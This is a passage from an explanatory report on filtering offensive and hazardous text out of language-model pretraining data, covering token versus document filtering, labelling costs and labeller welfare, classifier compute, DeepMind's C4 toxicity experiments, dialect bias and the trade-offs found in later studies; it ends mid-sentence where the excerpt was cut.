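The researchers tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model still sees a flagged token as part of the context, but training ignores how well it predicted that token. The model can therefore use the token to make sense of the rest of the page without being trained to write it. Removal adds a step to loss masking by replacing each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

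Researchers trained a series of models with 521 million parameters on text from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The advantage was much larger in their biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. With token removal, these models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

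Token labels are harder to get than document labels because marking millions of tokens by hand is impractical. Rathi and Radford derived them from the internal activity of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. They chose 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then also marked neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that the label would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

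Running this procedure on a whole corpus would have been too expensive, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier used the text on both sides of each token, which it needs to distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus. It had 224 million parameters and an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. A small classifier built for the task can therefore be both more accurate and cheaper than a larger general-purpose one.

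Rathi and Radford tested how much label errors matter by flipping some of the labels at random. The best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A small increase in errors from that level made the filter much less effective, while further increases did less additional damage. They could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removed nearly all the medical text along with a lot of other text, and then training a larger model on what was left. This approach, shown in the third row of the table on the invented corpus, works only for a developer with text and computing power to spare. Even then, the more aggressive filters made models somewhat worse at everything.

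Token classifiers tolerated imprecise labels better than document classifiers did. The researchers trained a weak classifier, used it to label new text, and trained a stronger classifier on the result. The stronger token classifier was more accurate than the weak one that labelled its training text, whereas the stronger document classifier was less accurate than its weak counterpart. Token classifiers trained on whole-document labels were also only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. A developer might therefore be able to have people or models label whole documents and still filter by token.

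It is less clear that any of this would work for offensive text. Loss masking seems well suited to a news report that quotes a slur, because the model could learn from the report without being trained to produce the slur. But offensive text, unlike medical text, often has no vocabulary of its own. In "People like you should have been drowned at birth", no single word is offensive, so the classifier would have to flag the whole sentence, and the model would still learn every word in it from other pages. Rathi and Radford make a similar point to explain why their filtered models could still be taught to refuse medical questions, although earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognising it. They argue that medical terms are largely new to a model whose training skipped them, while the words in toxic text also appear in harmless settings. They expect their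 findings to extend to traits such as toxicity, but they have not tested this.

### Having people read the corpus

At one minute per document, labelling the whole hypothetical corpus by hand would take one billion minutes, or about 16.7 million hours. That is a year's work for more than 8,000 full-time employees. One minute is optimistic, because a 1,000-token English document is about 750 words, which most adults need around three minutes to read.

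Perrigo's investigation for TIME gives figures from a real labelling project. In late 2021 OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to have workers in Kenya label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or two to four minutes each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, roughly comparable in length to the invented documents. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

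| Passages per nine-hour shift | Hours for one billion documents | Cost at $12.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36 million | $450 million |
| 150 | 60 million | $750 million |
| 70 | 129 million | $1.6 billion |

Having a second person check every label would double these sums. The invented corpus is also small by current standards, with less than a tenth as many tokens as Grok 4.5's. So developers pay people to label a sample, then train a classifier on it. OpenAI, for example, sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama for labelling, under contracts worth about $200,000. It planned to use the labels to train a detector that would check ChatGPT's answers and could also remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

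Even this much smaller job harmed people who did it. Around three dozen workers took part. They earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, according to payslips and other documents that Perrigo reviewed. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. Most earned a basic $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read. They said the counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

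A classifier learns what to look for from examples of the worst text, so the sample that labellers read is far more disturbing than the corpus it comes from. TIME later reported that Richard Mathenge, who worked in the group, spent months classifying such material. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate dispute over collecting violent and sexual images, some of them illegal. This spared the workers further exposure, but some lost their jobs and most of the others moved to lower-paid work. One told Perrigo that the team had objected because they relied on the job to support their families.

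In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the first of its kind in Africa. The court cases since then have mostly concerned Facebook moderators, who did similar work for Sama but did not label text for OpenAI. In February 2026 the court again postponed its ruling in a case brought by 184 of them, according to Tech-ish. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings.

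Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 and focused on labelling data. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a large contract, WHIO reported, and by November it was going into liquidation, according to TIME (2026). Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that moderators' complaints about their mental health were again putting pressure on Meta that month. Data labelling continues in Kenya, where Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes workers as still underpaid for training and moderating AI systems and reports that the Data Labelers Association is fighting for better conditions.

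Newer filters require people to read far less. Two specialists labelled 491 pages for Mendu and colleagues, and GPT-4o labelled the other three million. Rathi and Radford also used labels from models. This spares people a great deal of disturbing material, but fewer people check whether the labels are right. Only 43 of the 491 pages were toxic pages on hate and violence, so GPT-4o's scores for that category are rough estimates. More human labels would make those estimates more reliable, but people would have to read more of the disturbing pages.

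### The computing cost of a classifier

The amount of computation needed to run a classifier depends mainly on its size. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out information that could help people make biological weapons, uses these approximations to estimate how much computation its filter requires.

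Let c be the number of parameters in the classifier, N the number in the model that the developer wants to train, and D the number of tokens in the corpus. Scoring the corpus then takes 2cD operations and training on it takes 6ND. The size of the corpus cancels out:

2cD / 6ND = c / 3N.

The table applies this formula to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Classifier | Parameters | Cost as a share of training |
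|---|---|---|
| A small language model | 7 billion | 3.3% |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.19% |
| Rathi and Radford's token classifier | 224 million | 0.11% |
| HarmFormer | 149 million | 0.07% |

A dedicated classifier therefore needs almost no compute compared with training. A classifier as large as the model would need a third as much compute as the training run. Some current models use only part of their parameters for each token. For these, N should count only the active parameters, so any given classifier needs more compute relative to training.

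The formula also assumes that the developer scores exactly the text the model trains on. As the previous section described, Reflection discarded about 86% of its English web text after removing duplicates. If it had scored all of that text for harm first, it would have processed about seven tokens for each one it kept, and the 3.3% would have become more than 20%. Developers therefore have a good reason to filter for offensive text last, after the steps that need less compute. They can also spread the scoring compute over several models trained on the same corpus, as *CoLoR-Filter* (2024) notes for data selection in general.

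The most accurate classifiers are often too expensive to run on a whole corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic compared six methods of finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best method used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions and reached an F1 score of 0.96. Scanning the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

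Developers can cut computing costs further by combining methods. EleutherAI, the research group that led the *Deep Ignorance* work, first searched every document for terms on a list, which takes very little computing. The filter immediately approved the documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 90% of the total, and sent only the rest to ModernBERT-large. If those remaining documents are of average length, the classifier needs about a tenth of the computing. However, the whole system's recall can't be higher than the list's. This tradeoff is reasonable for biological weapons, because it is hard to write about them without technical terms, but poor for insults, which people can write without using any listed term.

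### Retraining a model to test each filter

Scores on labelled documents don't show whether a filter changes the finished model. Chen and colleagues found this when they combined their chosen small classifier with the one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been more accurate on the labelled documents. The combined filter was meant to lower the model's score on questions about weapons, but the model trained with it did slightly better on them than a model trained with no filter. The researchers suspected that the labelled documents were the cause, because other language models had written them and real web pages may look quite different.

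Finding this out required training models from scratch. Chen and colleagues trained them in pairs, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered. A model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone, so they drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool to give both models the same number of examples. Testing another filter or threshold means training another model.

Training models to test a filter usually takes much more compute than the filtering. EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. By the formula above, each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Scoring the whole hypothetical corpus of a trillion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter classifier would take fewer, about 1.4 × 10²². A developer who wants to compare three filter thresholds against no filter has to do four such training runs.

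Shortcuts make tests of a filter less reliable. One shortcut is to apply the filter only to the last part of training, but when Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through, the filter was about ten times less effective. Another is to use small models. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, so a trial on a small model could lead a developer to reject a filter that would have worked on a larger one. Very small models also do so badly on many tests that filtering can't lower their scores much. Even with the medium-sized models of Chen and colleagues, the best filter reduced the score on the weapons questions only from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. This is less of a problem when measuring offensiveness, because even a weak model can produce an insult.

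Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that such experiments are rare in public research because they take so much time and money. She said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can afford them but reveal little about their pretraining, partly to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. Most of the public evidence on filters for offensive text therefore comes from models much smaller than the ones people use.

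## DeepMind's test: one corpus filtered at three thresholds

Gehman and colleagues filtered only the text they used for extra training, after GPT-2 had already learned from its whole corpus. Two studies in 2021 filtered the corpus before pretraining. In August, *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) reported lower toxicity scores for small models trained on filtered text. In September, the AI company DeepMind published a more thorough test. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, whose creators had already removed every page containing a word on Shutterstock's list.

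The researchers scored the 365 million documents in C4 with Perspective and made three filtered versions, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, by deleting every document that scored above the threshold. They trained a standard model on all of C4 and further models on the filtered versions. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models with smaller corpora did not get less training. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, in which a model memorises a small corpus instead of learning from it.

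The table gives the toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

| Threshold | Documents kept | No prompt | Inoffensive prompt | Offensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

This is good evidence that filtering before pretraining works, because the models differed only in their training text. Most of the benefit came from the lightest filtering. On offensive prompts, deleting the highest-scoring 15% of documents lowered the probability by 24 points, and deleting another 63% lowered it by only 22 more. Stricter filtering gave better results except that, without a prompt, the model filtered at 0.1 did slightly worse than the one filtered at 0.2.

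On offensive prompts, the strictest filter cut the probability of at least one offensive output in 25 attempts from 0.87 to 0.41, but this understates its effect on each output. If every prompt carried the same risk, the share of offensive outputs would have fallen from about 8% to about 2%. The filter also looked better when the researchers let the models write up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences, with the probability on offensive prompts falling from 0.86 to 0.24. The usual limit of 20 tokens can cut a word short and leave a swear word behind.

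### The documents that the filter removed

Only 0.6% of C4 documents, or about 2.2 million, had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. The strictest filter removed about 287 million documents, so more than 99% of those it removed had scores that rated them more likely harmless than not. Even at the mildest threshold, 0.2, this was true of about 96% of the removed documents.

Some of those lower-scoring documents were offensive too. Welbl and colleagues assume that Perspective's scores are probabilities. If they are, the number of documents between each pair of thresholds implies that roughly 28 million to 62 million of the removed documents, or 10% to 21%, were offensive.

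That range is probably too high. It would make at least 8% of C4 offensive, whereas Mendu and colleagues, using a different definition, classed only 2% to 4% of pages in three web corpora as toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) also dispute that the scores are probabilities. They say that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, the company adjusted the scores on a test set in which half of the comments were toxic. If so, the scores would overstate how likely a document is to be offensive in a corpus where offensive text is rare. Finding the true share would require people to read a sample of the removed documents.

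The thresholds were low compared with the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues advise for content moderation. A threshold of 0.05 removes a document that Perspective gives a 94% chance of being harmless. The researchers add that Jigsaw focuses on higher scores when reducing bias, so its work may do little for documents in this range. By comparison, the stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which had a much narrower target, removed about 8% of pretraining documents.

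The filter may also have missed offensive text in long documents. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. If this limit already applied in 2021 and DeepMind submitted whole documents, the filter scored only about the first quarter of an average C4 document. Abuse in the comments at the bottom of a page would then have stayed in even the most strictly filtered corpus.

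### Filtering the outputs instead

Developers can also filter the model's outputs instead of the corpus. In DeepMind's test, the model generated a continuation, and a separate classifier based on BERT, a small language model, scored it for toxicity. The filter accepted the continuation if it scored below 0.01. Otherwise the model generated another, up to four in all, and if none passed, the filter returned the one with the lowest score. The table shows the toxicity probability of 20-token outputs on offensive prompts.

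| Training corpus | Outputs unfiltered | Outputs filtered |
|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Filtering only the outputs did better than the strictest data filter, 0.31 against 0.41. The gap was wider on inoffensive prompts, 0.05 against 0.17. The strictest data filter did better only for longer outputs on offensive prompts, 0.24 against 0.29.

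The two methods work well together because the output filter can return a clean continuation only if at least one of its four attempts is clean, and this happens more often with a model that seldom writes offensive text. For most developers, the threshold in the second row looks like the best choice. It halves the output filter's remaining failures and removes 15% of the documents, while the threshold in the last row removes 78%.

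An output filter leaves the model's abilities intact and is easy to replace when a better classifier becomes available. But it can quadruple the computation needed to generate an answer, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. They can't do the same with the effects of a data filter, which are part of the model itself.

Welbl and colleagues also tried PPLM, a steering method that shifts a model's internal activations as it writes. It lowered the standard model's probability on offensive prompts only to 0.76. When they added it to the strictest data filter and the output filter, the probability stayed at 0.08.

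### Poorer predictions

The filtered models were worse at predicting text. In the table below, the first three columns of figures show the loss on C4 documents with low Perspective scores, C4 documents with high scores, and Wikipedia articles. The last column shows accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a story passage, which requires using the earlier sentences. The bottom row shows a smaller model trained on all of C4.

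| Model | Documents scoring below 0.1 | Documents scoring 0.5 or more | Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| Standard, 417 million parameters | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

Over C4 as a whole, the strictest filter raised the loss to about that of the small model, which has less than a third as many parameters. Most of the increase came from text unlike the filtered corpus. On low-scoring documents and on Wikipedia, the strictly filtered model still had a slightly lower loss than the small one.

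The differences are easier to understand as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The strictest filter raised perplexity from about 10 to 12 on low-scoring documents and from about 14 to 34 on the highest-scoring ones. A developer may welcome the larger increase, since the aim was to make the model bad at offensive text, but the highest-scoring documents also include harmless ones that Perspective misjudged. A model that predicts abuse badly may also be less useful for recognising it. A classifier that used the strictly filtered model's internal activations to detect offensive text had an F1 of 0.73, down from 0.78.

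The LAMBADA result is harder to discount. The strictly filtered model scored seven points lower than the small one on ordinary stories, even though the researchers had trained it for at least as many steps. The mildest filter lowered the score by only 1.6 points. The strict threshold of 0.05 may remove a lot of fiction, in which characters quarrel, swear and die, but the experiment did not test this.

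People who read the models' outputs noticed little of this. They found the strictly filtered model's text as grammatical as the standard model's, and scored it only one or two points out of 100 lower for comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt.

### What people thought of the outputs

Welbl and colleagues had 49 people rate the offensiveness of 300 outputs from each version of the model, with at least three ratings per output. The raters saw the prompt but judged only what the continuation added. If a prompt insulted a people and the continuation praised their folk songs, the continuation counted as inoffensive. Because high-scoring outputs had become rare, the researchers included more of them in the sample and then weighted the results to correct for this.

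The human ratings fell as the filters became stricter, broadly in line with Perspective's scores. This makes it unlikely that the filters had only taught the models to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic. But the raters often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, compared with 0.77 for the two specialists who labelled web pages for Mendu and colleagues. They were unsure how to judge sarcasm, news about violence, quoted insults and rudeness towards Nazis. Although no more than 30% of the texts scored above 0.5 on Perspective, 62% of the raters said in a survey during the task that it affected their well-being more than similar work without offensive text.

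Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, Welbl and colleagues found that the average human rating dropped almost to zero under the strongest combinations of methods, while the average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85. Most of the texts that Perspective still flagged were false positives, as is to be expected once offensive outputs are rare.

The paper prints seven examples from the strictly filtered model with the output filter added. They include a beer description that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass lessons that scored 0.95. Five of the seven contain a word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", that begins with the letters of an ethnic slur, which may have raised their Perspective scores.

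Other false positives mentioned minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's outputs that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 of these texts and judged about a third offensive, a third harmless and a third unclear. The strictly filtered model's score of 0.41 on offensive prompts therefore overstates how often it was offensive, and stricter filtering might lower the score further without making the model less offensive.

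### The same classifier as filter and judge

DeepMind used Perspective both to filter the training text and to grade the models. The researchers said they could have filtered with their BERT classifier, but they chose Perspective because it matched the test most closely. As a result, removing harmless text that Perspective scores as too toxic improves a model's grade. Offensive text that Perspective misses stays in the corpus, and Perspective also misses the same kind of text in the model's outputs. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

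The output filter didn't have this advantage because it used a different classifier, but it still beat the data filters on most measures. The August 2021 study also avoided the problem, since it used Perspective only for grading. Its filter used a language model to calculate how likely certain harmful phrases were in the context of each document. Models trained on the filtered text still had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with a word list.

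Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report figures in *IF-GUIDE* that can be used to estimate the size of the bias. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, then trained it again after removing documents that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify, an open classifier. They trained it a third time after removing documents that contained banned words. In both cases they replaced the removed documents with clean ones. The table gives the toxicity probability on offensive prompts, graded first by Detoxify and then by a classifier for implied hostility such as stereotyping.

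| Training text | Graded by Detoxify | Graded by the other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Word-list filter | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Detoxify filter | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The Detoxify filter reduced the probability by 40% when measured with Detoxify and by 30% on the other measure. Using Detoxify both to filter and to measure can't explain all of that difference, because the benefit of the word list, which doesn't use Detoxify, also shrank from 25% to 20%. Most of the effect of filtering is therefore real.

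The second row also gives the comparison that the audits of C4 lacked. A word list makes a model less offensive, but a classifier worked better in this test.

### Dialects and minority topics

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), published several months before DeepMind's paper, tested four ways of making GPT-2 less offensive: further training on inoffensive text, two methods that steered the model as it wrote, and picking the least offensive of ten outputs. All four reduced offensive text, but they also made the model worse at handling language used by minorities. With PPLM, one of the steering methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned a minority identity. When the prompt was in African American English, the altered models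 tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blamed the labelled data behind all four methods. They expected it to have the same bias against the dialect that Sap and colleagues had found in 2019. Because a lot of abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" were also unusually common in text that really was offensive. A model that is trained on such data to avoid offensive text also learns to avoid the dialect and these words.

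DeepMind found that filtering before pretraining has similar effects. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Among the ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best, followed by text about Asian Americans, African Americans and European Americans. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. The standard model was already worse at predicting African American English, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77.

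The filtered model did not become ruder to speakers of the dialect. The researchers used tweets as prompts and compared Perspective's scores with human ratings. The first two columns are toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations, and the last two are average ratings of single continuations, so only the gap between dialects can be compared across the two pairs.

| Model | Perspective, African American English | Perspective, white-aligned English | Human raters, African American English | Human raters, white-aligned English |
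|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective labeled more outputs as offensive after prompts in African American English, both before and after filtering. The human raters found almost no difference between the dialects, and the small gap in the bottom row is within the margin of error. With only 100 texts for each combination, the raters could have missed a modest difference, but the gap in Perspective's labels probably came largely from its bias against the dialect.

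Welbl and colleagues also warn that loss can fail to reveal a bias, and they prove it for output filters. Suppose a filter accepts every document it approves of and accepts any other with a small probability ε. The probability of a document the filter dislikes can then shrink by at most a factor of ε, so its total loss rises by at most −ln ε. Spread over a document of n tokens, the increase per token is at most

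−ln ε / n.

If ε is one in 100 million and a document has 500 tokens, this comes to less than 0.04. A filter that rejected nearly every text about female actors would therefore barely change the loss, even though the system would almost never write about them. So a small increase in loss on a group's text doesn't rule out bias, although a large increase is a sign of it.

Later studies have found the same pattern with other filters. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated filters and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English. They also had three speakers of the dialect read C4 texts that an automatic tool had labelled as African American English. Even in the best-supported group, fewer than half of the texts contained recognisable features of the dialect, and many of the others were lists of search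 terms or rappers' names. C4 therefore probably contains even less of the dialect than the official figure of 0.07% of documents, and a strict filter reduces that small amount further.

Filtering outputs instead of training data does not remove the problem, because the guardrails Stranisci and colleagues audited were similarly biased against sentences about transgender people.

### Later evidence on the costs

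The scores from 2021 can no longer be reliably compared with those of newer models. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the standard set of prompts with Perspective in February 2023. The number rated offensive had fallen from about 22,000 to about 12,000 because Jigsaw had retrained the classifier. DeepMind's comparison of its own models should still hold if the researchers scored them all around the same time. Its comparison with GPT-2 is weaker because the GPT-2 figures came from the 2020 study.

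Coalson and colleagues' results suggest that a moderate filter need not make a model much worse. Their Detoxify filter left perplexity on inoffensive text almost unchanged, at 18.6 compared with 18.7, and lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 50.9% to 49.1%. They also found two methods that reduced offensive outputs more than filtering did. Using a second model to steer the outputs away from offensive words lowered the probability of an offensive output on offensive prompts to 0.25. Their own method, IF-Guide, lowered it to 0.10. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to offensive outputs and penalises the model for predicting them, a stronger measure than deleting them. But IF-Guide also raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2.

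Strict filtering may also harm large models more than it harmed DeepMind's. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that low-quality text harms models trained with little computing power, but that large models trained for long enough benefit from it. That study concerns low-quality text in general rather than offensive text. Still, DeepMind's 1.4-billion-parameter models could train on 22% of C4 without overfitting, whereas a developer who needs trillions of tokens may not have enough text left after filtering out that much.

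## Twenty-eight models compared: how filtering shrinks the data and what is lost

DeepMind judged the side effects of filtering mainly by how well its models predicted text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested abilities closer to what people use models for, such as answering questions and recognising abuse. They trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained some on versions of C4 without its word-list rule, and others on versions of the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, court records and computer code. Each version differed from the original in one respect: its age, its sources, or a filter for quality or offensiveness.

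To filter for offensiveness, the researchers scored every document with Perspective and removed those above one of five thresholds. They also tried removing only the least offensive documents, those scoring below 0.06. The table gives the results for C4. Changes in question answering and recognition are percentages relative to the model trained on all of C4. The last two columns give the toxicity probability, again over 25 continuations.

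| Documents removed | Data kept | Question answering | Recognising offensive text | Inoffensive prompts | Offensive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.7% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −0.9% | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −1.6% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −1.8% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −5.2% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
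| Containing a listed word | 79% | – | −1.8% | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% | +1.4% | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Stricter filters made the outputs less offensive, as in DeepMind's test. On a separate set of prompts about gender, race and religion, the share of offensive continuations fell from 3.9% to 1.2% under the strictest filter. But the stricter filters also lowered scores on questions unrelated to offensive language. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per filter, so a difference as small as 0.2% may be chance, and the steady decline over five thresholds is better evidence than any single figure.

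At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 24% of the data, but only 0.6% of documents in DeepMind's copy of C4 scored that high. Part of the gap probably comes from counting tokens instead of documents. The word list removed 21% of the data in this study, which matches the share of tokens that Dodge and colleagues found. High-scoring documents in C4 were also about 2.5 times as long as average. In addition, the word list had already removed many high-scoring pages from DeepMind's copy. These differences may not explain the whole gap, so a developer can't predict from a threshold alone how much text a filter will remove.

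The study also tested C4's own word-list rule, which worked fairly well. It lowered the toxicity probability on inoffensive prompts from 0.42 to 0.32, close to the 0.30 reached with Perspective, which removed slightly more text. Perspective did clearly better on offensive prompts. But on the Pile, the word list did better on offensive prompts than Perspective at any threshold. The toxicity probability was 0.76 with the word list and 0.79 with Perspective's strictest threshold.

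### Recognising and producing offensive text

To test recognition, the researchers trained each pretrained model further on labelled examples of abuse, then measured how reliably it ranked offensive texts above inoffensive ones in four tests. The strictest filter lowered the score on ToxiGen, a collection of subtle statements about minorities, only from 91.1 to 90.2. But it lowered the score on the hardest part of DynaHate, whose examples are meant to fool classifiers, from 84.2 to 75.6. Thousands of further training steps on labelled abuse didn't make up for what the filtered model had missed in pretraining.

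The model trained after removing the least offensive text was the best at recognizing offensive text on all four tests. It was also the most offensive model, writing something offensive for half of the inoffensive prompts. A likely reason for both results is that a model learns how people express hostility from hostile examples, and can use that knowledge to detect insults or to write them.

The trade-off is mild until the filter becomes very strict. At a threshold of 0.5, the three measures of offensive output fell by 35% on average, and recognition fell by 1.8%. At 0.3, offensive output fell by 52%, but the drop in recognition was nearly three times as large.

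Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritise a model's ability to recognise offensive content during pretraining, because they can curb offensive outputs later through post-training or steering. This is good advice for a company building a moderation tool. A company that needs both a chatbot and a moderation tool could train two models on different corpora, and the moderation model could be small. But the chatbot still needs some ability to recognise abuse, for example to summarise a harassment complaint or to notice that a user wants help bullying a colleague. The advice is also weaker for downloadable models, because their users can skip steering and may undo the post-training.

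### Why books score high on both scales

Longpre and colleagues found that how offensive a text is and how well it is written are largely unrelated, so a single filter can't be relied on to remove both offensive and badly written text. Documents with high Perspective scores were of higher average quality than those with low scores, and high-quality and low-quality documents contained similar amounts of profanity.

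Books are the clearest example. They had the most profane, toxic and sexual text of any source in the Pile, but also ranked among the highest in quality. The quality classifier, which Google had used for its PaLM model, gives high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia and books, so books were bound to do well. They consist mostly of complete, edited sentences, but they also contain characters who swear, threaten each other and have sex. Perspective scores the words without regard to the story, so an offensiveness filter can remove a novel that a quality filter would easily keep.

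Books made up about 7% of the Pile's text. Removing them cut a model's offensive output by 6.2%, more than removing any other source did. The model's recognition of offensive text also fell by 1.3%, and its question answering by 2.7%. Removing Wikipedia, which made up only 2% of the text, raised offensive output by 4.2%.

Quality filters also made models slightly more offensive. On C4, four versions of the filter raised the toxicity probability on inoffensive prompts from 0.42 to between 0.44 and 0.46. The researchers' two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by almost as much on some measures, but the probability rose under all four versions, on both kinds of prompt. The rise fits the audit by Stranisci and Hardmeier, in which quality filters kept harmful sentences more often than average sentences. Removing the highest-quality text also made outputs more offensive, and nobody has explained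 why both filters had this effect.

### Less offensive text, or just less text?

The study does not separate the effect of removing offensive text from the effect of having less data, because every stricter filter left a corpus that was both less offensive and smaller. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to train another model on C4 with 39% of it deleted at random. They acknowledge that the decline in question answering may come from the smaller amount of data.

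Other results from the same study suggest that the amount of text removed was not the main cause, and that which text is removed matters more. The mildest quality filter removed 9% of C4 and raised question-answering scores by 2.5%. The strictest removed 54% and still raised them by 0.7%. Removing all code and mathematics from the Pile cut 19% of the text but lowered scores by only 0.1%, while removing the much smaller collection of books lowered them by 2.7%.

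The models also all trained on the same number of tokens, about 185 billion, so those with a smaller corpus went through it more often. Without its word-list rule, C4 has roughly 200 billion tokens, and the model with the strictest filter probably made fewer than two passes over the remaining text. Later experiments show that this little repetition does almost no harm.

The drop in question-answering scores therefore probably comes from the particular documents that the filter removed. This doesn't show that insults help a model answer questions, because at a threshold of 0.3 much of the deleted text was probably harmless, such as news reports, advice pages and stories that Perspective scored too high. Scores fell most on questions about web pages and Wikipedia, by 4.4% and 3.8%. They fell by only 1.4% on questions about books, so a shortage of fiction can't explain most of the loss. Researchers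 could settle the matter by removing an equal number of harmless documents with the same lengths and subjects and comparing the two models.

### How far repetition makes up for removed text

How much a smaller corpus matters depends first on how much text a model needs. A widely used rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule comes from the Chinchilla experiments of 2022, which described the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

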